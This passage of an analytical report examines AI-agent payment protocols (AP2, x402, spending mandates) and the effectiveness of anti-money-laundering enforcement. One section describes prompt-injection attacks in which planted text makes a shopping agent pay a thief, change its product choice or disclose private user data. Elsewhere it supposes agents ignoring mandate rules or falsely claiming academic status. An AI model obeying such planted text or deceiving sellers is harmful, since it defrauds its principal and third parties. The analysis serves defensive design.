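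| x402 | Holder of the wallet key | Amount and recipient | Often no bank is involved | None in the basic exchange |

The last column is less alarming for card payments than it looks, because Davidovic and Tourpe note that sanctions screening and anti-money-laundering filters continue to run alongside the new mandates. With x402, a facilitator or stablecoin issuer may screen addresses, but a signature can be valid whether or not they do.

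The mandates could give banks more help with those checks. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the seller's identifier and display name and makes the website optional. It has no standard field for the seller's legal name, address or owner, and its sample describes the payer's card only by the last four digits. A bank couldn't properly screen either party from the mandate alone. Adding legal names and countries would be easy, but the scheme would then have to limit who could read them.

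### Fixed rules around a varying model

An AI model's choices vary from one run to the next. Developers can reduce this variation, but Davidovic and Tourpe argue that doing so doesn't guarantee the repeatable decisions that payment authorisation needs. They would let the model search and propose, then use fixed rules to determine whether the payment proceeds. People still choose the rules, including who goes on a sanctions list.

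The framework allows a failed payment to go back to the agent for revision. This is useful when the agent has proposed a $210 order against a $200 limit, but risky for money laundering checks, because an agent that learns why a payment failed can change the amount or the recipient and try again. An AI agent could try hundreds of variations, where a person might give up after three refusals. Banks already have to keep reports of suspicious activity secret from customers for a similar reason. Banks could tell an agent exactly how it exceeded its mandate, give no detail when a payment fails a laundering check, and limit the number of retries.

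Davidovic and Tourpe also want human approval for high-value payments and shut-offs in payment systems, because some payments are hard to reverse. Financial markets already use shut-offs for automated trading, but these rely on regulated firms with central control. An attacker could trigger a shut-off to stop an honest company from paying anybody. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore favour several shut-offs, controlled by different parties, that restrict payments in stages. The importer's bank might first cut the agent's limit to $20, then ask the importer to approve each payment, and stop all payments only if the problem continued. If the agent pays from a self-held wallet, the stablecoin issuer may be the only company able to stop payments, and it can usually only freeze the whole address.

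### Compliance checks inside a stablecoin payment

A stablecoin payment can also pass through a smart contract that checks it before releasing the money. See and Tan built a demonstration, described in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026). Both work for public bodies in Singapore, one at the central bank, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

Their system has three AI agents: a buyer, a seller and a compliance agent. The buyer signs an x402-style payment, and the compliance agent submits it to a smart contract that applies sanctions and source-of-funds rules. The contract can pass the payment, fail it or mark it as pending, and it records the result on the blockchain. The AI agents can negotiate, but fixed code determines the result, much as Davidovic and Tourpe recommend.

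See and Tan demonstrated two cases. In the first, the payment passed every check and settled immediately. In the second, the payment exceeded a threshold above which the buyer had to show where the money came from. The compliance agent proposed splitting the payment in two. The first part settled, and a contract held the rest until the buyer supplied the missing evidence.

The first part of the split payment closely resembles structuring, except that the full sum is visible to the system, which holds back the remainder. A criminal could still take delivery of whatever the first part bought, abandon the rest of the payment and start again with another wallet. To prevent this, the contract would have to add up payments across all of the buyer's wallets.

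The paper reports no error rates, costs or speeds. Neither demonstration involved a sanctioned recipient, a false source-of-funds statement or an attack on the compliance agent, which are the cases a regulator would most want to see. The design also doesn't address buyers who bypass the check by sending ordinary stablecoins directly to the seller. Tornado Cash's website filter could be bypassed too. The check becomes compulsory only if the stablecoin itself blocks unchecked transfers or sellers reject unchecked payments.

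### Attacks that leave the signatures intact

Little security research on these protocols has been published, and it contains more analysis than testing. Mao and colleagues reviewed papers, protocol documents and incident reports, and identified twelve ways in which a failure in one part of an AI agent's payment system can cause harm in another. For example, planted text can mislead the model into sending money to a thief, even when the wallet it uses is secure. They consider some of the twelve more speculative because few published works directly support them. They also describe AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. Google now publishes working samples, but these provide little evidence about security at scale.

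*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), one of the few experiments, tested a shopping agent built on a version of AP2 earlier than 0.2. Fairly simple planted text could change which product the agent preferred, and other prompts made it disclose private user data. These attacks didn't require a forged signature, so a mandate alone can't prevent them.

The specifications also leave gaps that tests of single purchases would probably miss. AP2's current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, as when an assistant delegates a purchase to a sub-agent. Mastercard's draft excludes the enrolment of credential providers and the work of relating the scheme to regulations, and others must do both properly before the signatures provide much assurance.

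### A $200 mandate in three cases

Suppose the importer signs a mandate that lets its AI agent spend up to $200 with two named data sellers in the next 24 hours. A similar sample from AP2 limits the agent to $200 at one shop within one hour, and the agent spends $199.

A limit of "at most $200" can be ambiguous, because AP2 has one kind of condition that caps each payment and another that caps the total. If the mandate uses only the first, AP2 tells the agent not to use the mandate again unless the seller or credential provider has rejected the previous attempt. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so the credential provider needs to keep its own count of payments.

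AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. The per-payment cap should be a whole number of cents, so the sample writes $200 as 20000, but another example uses 100.50. The cap on total spending appears to be in dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times too much. One missing transaction code disrupted Commonwealth Bank's reporting for nearly three years, so the inconsistency is worth fixing before anyone relies on these caps.

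The limits work well if someone hijacks the agent. An attacker may plant text to make the agent pay him, but the credential provider refuses because he isn't one of the two named sellers. He can still make the agent buy useless data, or collect the money if one of the named sellers is a marketplace he has joined, but the loss can't exceed $200. The AI agent AIxbt lost $100,000 in a single attack. It used a crypto wallet, and a seller might not have checked any mandate for such a payment, but Zhang and colleagues describe wallets that enforce limits themselves, whoever the recipient is.

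Hijacking is more dangerous before the importer signs. The agent drafts the mandate, so planted text could get it to include a thief's shop under a familiar-sounding name. The importer should notice this, but a 24-hour mandate must be renewed daily, and few people will read the 300th as carefully as the first. 30-day mandates would need only about twelve approvals a year, but each would give a hijacker a month to misuse it.

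The mandate also restrains an agent that breaks rules without being told to, though less completely. The agent can't send money through a sanctioned company that isn't on the mandate's list. But if the Treasury sanctions one of the two listed sellers that afternoon, the mandate remains valid, and only up-to-date screening will stop the payment. The agent could also tell a seller that the importer is a university to get an academic discount. That may be fraud, but the mandate would still allow the payment if it were within the $200 limit.

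The payment mandate doesn't cover incoming money either. If the agent agrees to receive a stranger's funds for an 8% commission, the mandate stops it from forwarding the money to another stranger but not from receiving it. None of these limits apply to a crypto wallet that the agent has opened for itself.

A criminal principal sets his agents' limits himself. He can own one of the named sellers, sign the mandate and have his agent pay $200 for worthless data. Every check then passes, because the payment matches what he authorised. With 100 agents each paying $200 a day, he would move $600,000 in 30 days, and he can sign a mandate for $50,000 to move money faster. The limits also protect him, because they cap how much thieves can steal through his agents. However, the signatures leave a useful trail for investigators, and the firm that handles the seller's payments still has to accept it as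 a customer.

### Who sets the limit

This supports the prediction that spending limits will protect principals from their AI agents better than they protect the public from principals. If the prediction is right, most payments in the first five laundering prosecutions involving signed mandates will have been within the mandates' limits. Cases in which the launderers mostly had to forge or exceed mandates would count against it.

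A limit benefits the public when it reduces what thieves can steal, and the benefit could be large if hijacking becomes common. But this benefit comes from protecting an honest principal, and the limit does not affect money that criminals already have.

A stronger objection is that someone other than the principal could set the limit. When Commonwealth Bank finally capped deposits at its machines at A$10,000 a day per account, customers couldn't raise the cap by signing a form. A platform could similarly hold new principals to $200 a day until it had checked them properly. If the cap covered all of a principal's agents together, the launderer with 100 agents could move $200 a day instead of $20,000. Honest companies would have to wait a few days for the checks before making larger purchases, which seems reasonable.

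A cap of this kind depends on knowing which agents share a principal, which the proposed Know Your Agent checks are meant to show. Without that knowledge, the cap would be as easy to get around as Binance's daily withdrawal limit, which applied separately to each account.

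## What the enforcement record achieved and what it cost

Firms worldwide spent an estimated $200 billion on the anti-financial crime system in 2023, according to RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, but nobody knows how much crime that money prevented. Any controls on AI agents would extend this system.

It is hard to tell whether anti-money-laundering controls reduce laundering, because nobody reports a successful scheme and a criminal who gives up on one leaves no trace. Officials also disagree about what the controls are for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) reports that policymakers and prosecutors across the EU named a range of goals, including reducing laundering, confiscating criminals' assets, fighting tax evasion and complying with FATF's recommendations, which a country can do without catching anybody.

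### Where the famous figures come from

The most common estimate puts money laundering at 2% to 5% of world GDP. Gara and colleagues attribute it to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and give the equivalent as $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. But the percentage range goes back at least to a 1998 speech by Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, who called it a probable consensus and showed no calculation.

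The UN office made a more serious attempt in 2011 by combining earlier studies. Its best estimates for 2009 were $2.1 trillion in criminal proceeds, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering through the financial system. According to an article on interest.co.nz, it put the "success rate" of the controls, meaning the share of laundered money that authorities seized or froze, at 0.2%. Several of the underlying studies relied on experts' guesses, so the combined estimates are partly guesswork too.

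Europol's usual figure, that EU authorities confiscate 1.1% of criminals' profits, comes from its 2016 report *Does crime still pay?* Authorities confiscated about €1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, and Europol took criminals' annual profits to be €110 billion. But the €110 billion was closer to an estimate of sales in illegal markets. A dealer who buys cocaine for €60 and sells it for €100 makes a profit of €40. If that 40% margin were typical, profits would have been €44 billion a year, and authorities would have confiscated 2.7% of them.

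The most pessimistic estimate, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the calculation. Pol acknowledged that the data were poorly validated.

Pol's rate is half the UN's because Pol divided roughly the same sum by a larger total, an estimate of all criminal proceeds instead of only the laundered part. The UN's rate, 0.2% of $1.6 trillion, also comes to about $3 billion. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that the controls got worse.

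Seizures also vary widely from year to year. In October 2025, US prosecutors asked a court to order the forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin that they linked to scam compounds in Cambodia. That amount is five times Pol's annual total for the whole world.

Even if Pol's rate were ten times too low, criminals would still keep 99% of the money. The stronger objection is that seizures are a poor measure of success. A dealer who has spent the proceeds on rent and wages has nothing left to seize, and controls that deter crime leave less money to confiscate.

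### What compliance costs

Pol put compliance costs at $300 billion a year, while RUSI put them at $200 billion. Axelsen and colleagues also give $200 billion, citing Forrester, a research firm, and LexisNexis, which sells compliance products and so benefits from high estimates. The total they cite also covers work against fraud, bribery and tax evasion, some of which banks would do anyway to protect themselves.

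About two-thirds of the money goes on customer due diligence. Suspicion reports attract more criticism but cost much less. Axelsen and colleagues cite an average of about two hours for each case that ends in a report, so the 4.8 million reports that American firms filed in 2025 would have taken about 5,300 people a full year to produce. Even at $100 an hour, that work would cost less than $1 billion, excluding time spent on alerts that did not lead to a report.

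Pol finds that compliance costs a hundred times the amount of money recovered. But as with a police force, the benefits also include the crime the system prevents. If criminals make $3 trillion a year and each of those dollars costs other people a dollar, a $200 billion system pays for itself as long as crime would be about 7% higher without it. That is a modest requirement, but nobody has shown that the system meets it.

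Enforcement also causes harm that doesn't appear in firms' accounts. Honest customers lose access to banking, and Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out that the American system can restrict civil liberties in ways that people often don't notice.

### The sceptics and their two diagnoses

Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, concluded that the available data "weakly suggest" that anti-money-laundering controls had no major effect in suppressing crime. They found only anecdotal evidence of how the controls affected laundering prices or people's willingness to commit crimes. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive.

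The sceptics disagree about why. Nazzari and Reuter put much of the blame on poor execution. Countries that pushed for the system left out important parts of it. The United States, for example, still doesn't impose full anti-money-laundering duties on lawyers and estate agents. Major banks also repeatedly failed to do their duty, and regulators supervised them badly. Pol suspects that the basic design is wrong, in which case stricter enforcement would mostly add to the cost.

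If the problem is poor execution, software could fix some of it, because software can apply a rule to every payment and has no sales incentive to skip it. If the design is at fault, extending it to AI agents would repeat the mistake faster. The four bank cases between 2012 and 2024 support the execution explanation, since basic checks would have caught much of what the banks missed. The email experiments with shell companies are better evidence of a design flaw, because a decade of stricter rules seems to have changed little.

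RUSI quotes a stronger passage in which Nazzari and Reuter treat the system's failure to reduce crime or laundering as beyond dispute. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, because laundering might have grown more without controls, and no one can measure how much there would have been.

### What defenders can point to

Even Nazzari and Reuter accept that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarizes their article, says American investigators often use suspicion reports to corroborate evidence or learn more about a suspect's activities. This fits the tax authority's figures, which show a filing about the main subject in nearly nine in ten criminal investigations.

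Reports can also reveal a pattern that no single bank or victim could see. In September 2026 FinCEN identified 33,904 reports about crypto investment scams run from overseas, covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster.

Recovering criminals' money depends on the same records. A court can't confiscate an account if nobody can prove who owns it, and before customer checks a launderer could open one under a false name such as "Joe Bogus". The Justice Department used the $586 million it took from Western Union to compensate fraud victims. Little is recovered worldwide, but without names and payment records the total would probably be close to zero.

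Defenders also argue that the controls make crime more expensive, and criminals' behaviour supports this claim. Liberty Reserve's customers paid extra for secrecy, and fraudsters give money mules a cut of every transfer. If the controls made no difference, criminals would open accounts in their own names and avoid both expenses.

It is less clear how much more expensive laundering has become. Axelsen and colleagues cite a laundering cost of just 3%. Plenitude Consulting's *US Treasury Releases 2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) reports the Treasury's view that professional networks, including Chinese ones, make crime more profitable. But low fees don't prove that banks are easy for launderers to use, because Chinese networks can charge drug traffickers little and sell their dollars at a premium to people trying to evade China's currency controls.

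The defenders have shown that the system is useful to detectives and a nuisance to criminals. Neither point establishes that there is less crime.

### Studies with something to compare

Very few studies can separate the effect of controls from everything else that changed at the time. The Italian study of bank inspections comes close, but it measured banks' reports rather than crime.

In the working paper *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams studied what happened after Colombia tightened its controls on banks in 2008. Deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, so the controls probably pushed drug money out of banks. But the banks that lost those deposits lent less in places with little or no trafficking, and small firms that relied on those banks invested and sold less.

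This is unusually good evidence that controls can change where criminals keep their money, but it doesn't show that they trafficked fewer drugs. Honest firms also bore some of the burden, which most calculations of compliance costs would leave out.

### Whether fines change banks

On October 13, 2026, the US Treasury announced a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America, the third largest in its history after those against Binance and TD Bank, according to Wiseman and Amiri's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026). *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026) states that the bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time and admitted wilfully breaking the law. The bank must now pay for an outside review to find others it missed. FinCEN credited a $750 million fine from the OCC, which some accounts list separately, against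 its own penalty, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

Bank of America earned about $27 billion in 2024, so the penalty amounts to about 16 days' profit. It is better to compare a penalty with what the bank gained by breaking the law than with its total profit, as critics often do. Suppose a bank saves $50 million a year for ten years by neglecting its monitoring, and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. The penalty must exceed $2 billion for neglect to lose money on average. Outsiders can rarely calculate this for a real bank, because they know neither the saving nor the chance of detection.

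Nearly every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for laundering failures, according to Global Anticorruption Blog, and some have paid more than once. FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $14.5 million in 2018 and $125 million in August 2026. MoneyGram also paid a second time after breaking its first agreement. Morrison Foerster describes recent enforcement as particularly focused on repeat offenders.

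Repeat fines are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem. A bank that handles billions of payments will break some rule eventually, just as a haulage company with 10,000 lorries will collect speeding tickets, and nobody publishes failures per million payments. Share prices are also hard to interpret. The studies that Nazzari and Reuter reviewed found that large fines, if anything, raised them. Investors may not care about the fines, or they may have already marked the shares down when the investigation began and been relieved when it ended.

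The best evidence that making banks pay changes their behaviour is Britain's refund rule, which requires a bank to pay soon after each fraud. TD's penalty, by contrast, came years after the neglect began, and shareholders paid it instead of the executives responsible.

### The few people who paid

Individuals seldom face punishment. Prosecutors charged no HSBC executive over the $881 million in drug money. Binance's founder served four months in prison. MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, Thomas Haider, settled with the government in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. In 2020 FinCEN fined a former risk officer at U.S. Bank $450,000, partly because the bank had capped its alerts based on how many staff it had to review them.

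Prosecutors have trouble holding individuals liable because criminal charges generally require knowledge or intent, and in a large bank one person sets the budget, another writes the rules and a third closes the alerts. Penalties can also fall on the wrong person. A compliance officer who risks personal ruin has a strong incentive to report everyone, which is the problem in Takáts's model, while the executive who refused to pay for more analysts keeps a bonus. Personal penalties would make more sense for whoever sets the budget. At a platform for AI agents, that person may be easier to identify because fewer people are involved between the budget decision and the software.

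### The United States gets its marks

FATF published its evaluation of the United States on December 1, 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a critical commentary by Pycraft (2026), reports that FATF called the system "mature and highly capable" and rated it high or substantial on nine of eleven outcomes. The other two, company ownership and the supervision of non-financial businesses such as law firms, got the lowest rating. Company ownership also got the lowest rating in 2016, according to FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016).

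The assessors noted that the American company ownership register was meant to cover 32 million companies but now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, less than 0.04% as many. They found that the United States had not shown this reduction to be proportionate to the risk. FATF wants federal authorities to have access to ownership information on American companies and has set a three-year roadmap. Meanwhile, FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the reports that American companies filed before it exempted them.

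The United States is now in "enhanced follow-up", which means it reports to FATF more often, but it is not on the list of countries with weak controls. FATF can therefore threaten its most powerful member with little more than embarrassment.

Treasury headlined its announcement with FATF's recognition of an effective system, while Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the US was falling short. FATF's evaluation supports both accounts.

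FATF (2026) says its new evaluations put more emphasis on results than earlier ones did. That is an improvement, because a country's compliance with the rules is a poor guide to its results. The United States complied or largely complied with 30 of FATF's 40 recommendations. Belgium did so with 33 but was rated only "moderate" on nine of the eleven outcomes, according to ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025). FATF's ratings of results are still visiting experts' judgments about investigations, seizures and supervision, and nobody measured whether Belgium has more laundering than the United States.

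### Punishing only serious failures

American regulators want to make a similar move from rules to results. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed new programme requirements for eleven kinds of firm, from banks to casinos and jewel dealers. The proposal would reserve serious action for "significant or systemic" failures, but a bank would get this protection only if it had first set up its controls properly.

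McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* lists some failures that would count, such as poor coverage of higher risks or data problems that materially weaken the controls. Minor deficiencies wouldn't automatically count. Banking regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before acting, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Banks could also earn credit for giving investigators useful information and for using AI effectively, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

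None of the proposals was final on October 26, when Morrison Foerster last reviewed them. FinCEN's proposal would take effect twelve months after the final rule is issued, so even a rule issued in January 2027 would not apply until January 2028.

Supporters of a focus on effectiveness argue that banks waste effort on paperwork that protects them from examiners but doesn't help catch criminals. When FinCEN suggested such a focus in 2020, many of the 111 comments it received supported the goal. A bank that no longer fears punishment for one late form can move analysts to investigating customers who might be criminals.

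Critics object that the proposal is vague. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* notes that FinCEN repeatedly asks the public whether its most important terms need clarifying. The proposal could even increase some penalties. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* counts two FinCEN enforcement actions in 2025 and an estimated 35 by other authorities. FinCEN may join more of these actions if it hears about all of them in advance.

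Past cases show how hard it is to separate systemic failures from technical errors. TD's decision to leave most of its payments unmonitored was plainly systemic. Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code looked like a small technical error, yet it hid nearly all the large deposits at the machines that launderers were using. A regulator who saw only the missing code might have taken no action. The most damaging faults in AI agents are likely to look technical too, so regulators should judge each fault by how much it hid and for how long.

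### What to measure from the start

Governments never collected the figures that would show whether bank controls work, and after fifty years it is too late to find out what would have happened without the controls. They still have a chance to collect such figures for AI agents, because agents make few payments so far.

It is too early to copy the whole anti-money-laundering system for payments by AI agents. Those payments came to at most about $1.9 million on x402 over sixteen months, and a compliance department of twenty people could cost more than that. For now, cheap controls make sense, such as identifying principals once, recording complaints and checking that the monitoring software sees every payment. More expensive controls could start automatically when a platform passes a certain payment volume, so that they don't arrive years late, as they did for Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines.

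A platform should first estimate how much crime it is missing. Suppose it has 200,000 principals and investigates 2,000 at random, whether or not they have triggered an alert. If six turn out to be laundering money, the platform probably has about 600 launderers, with a plausible range of 220 to 1,300. If its alerts caught 150 that year, it is catching about a quarter. The estimate is rough, and the investigations will miss skilled launderers, but no bank fined in the past fifty years could have produced even that. The IRS already audits random taxpayers to estimate tax evasion.

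Regulators could also introduce a new control at some platforms before others and choose the order by lottery. If fraud then fell at the first group and didn't rise at the rest, the control probably worked. They would have to watch both groups, because when Western Union closed its worst British outlets, fraud moved to others nearby.

| What to measure | Result that would support the controls | How it could mislead |
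|---|---|---|
| Crime in a random sample of principals | Falls once the controls start | Good launderers pass the investigation |
| Share of stolen money recovered | Rises | Victims may not notice tiny thefts |
| What criminals pay for a verified account | Rises | Demand may have grown instead |
| Investigations started by a report | More per thousand reports | Police often don't record what helped |
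| Honest principals refused or delayed | Stays low | People who never applied don't appear |

The controls would be justified if they prevented more harm than they cost firms and honest users. Crime that moved elsewhere wouldn't count as prevented. If a platform's controls cost $3 million a year and criminals would otherwise do $10 million of harm through it, the controls need to prevent more than 30% of that harm. For laundering, where the benefit may be an arrest two years later, regulators could instead set a minimum number of useful leads per million dollars spent, and drop reports that don't meet it.

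In 2024 FinCEN asked banks to include a standard phrase in any suspicious activity report about deepfakes, so that analysts could find those reports. It could do the same now for payments by AI agents, at almost no cost.

Governments have tended to count what is easy to count, so the first official statistics on crime involving AI agents' payments will probably consist of reports filed, accounts closed and penalties imposed. This prediction will be wrong if the United States, Britain or the EU publishes an estimate of this crime based on a random sample by the end of 2029.
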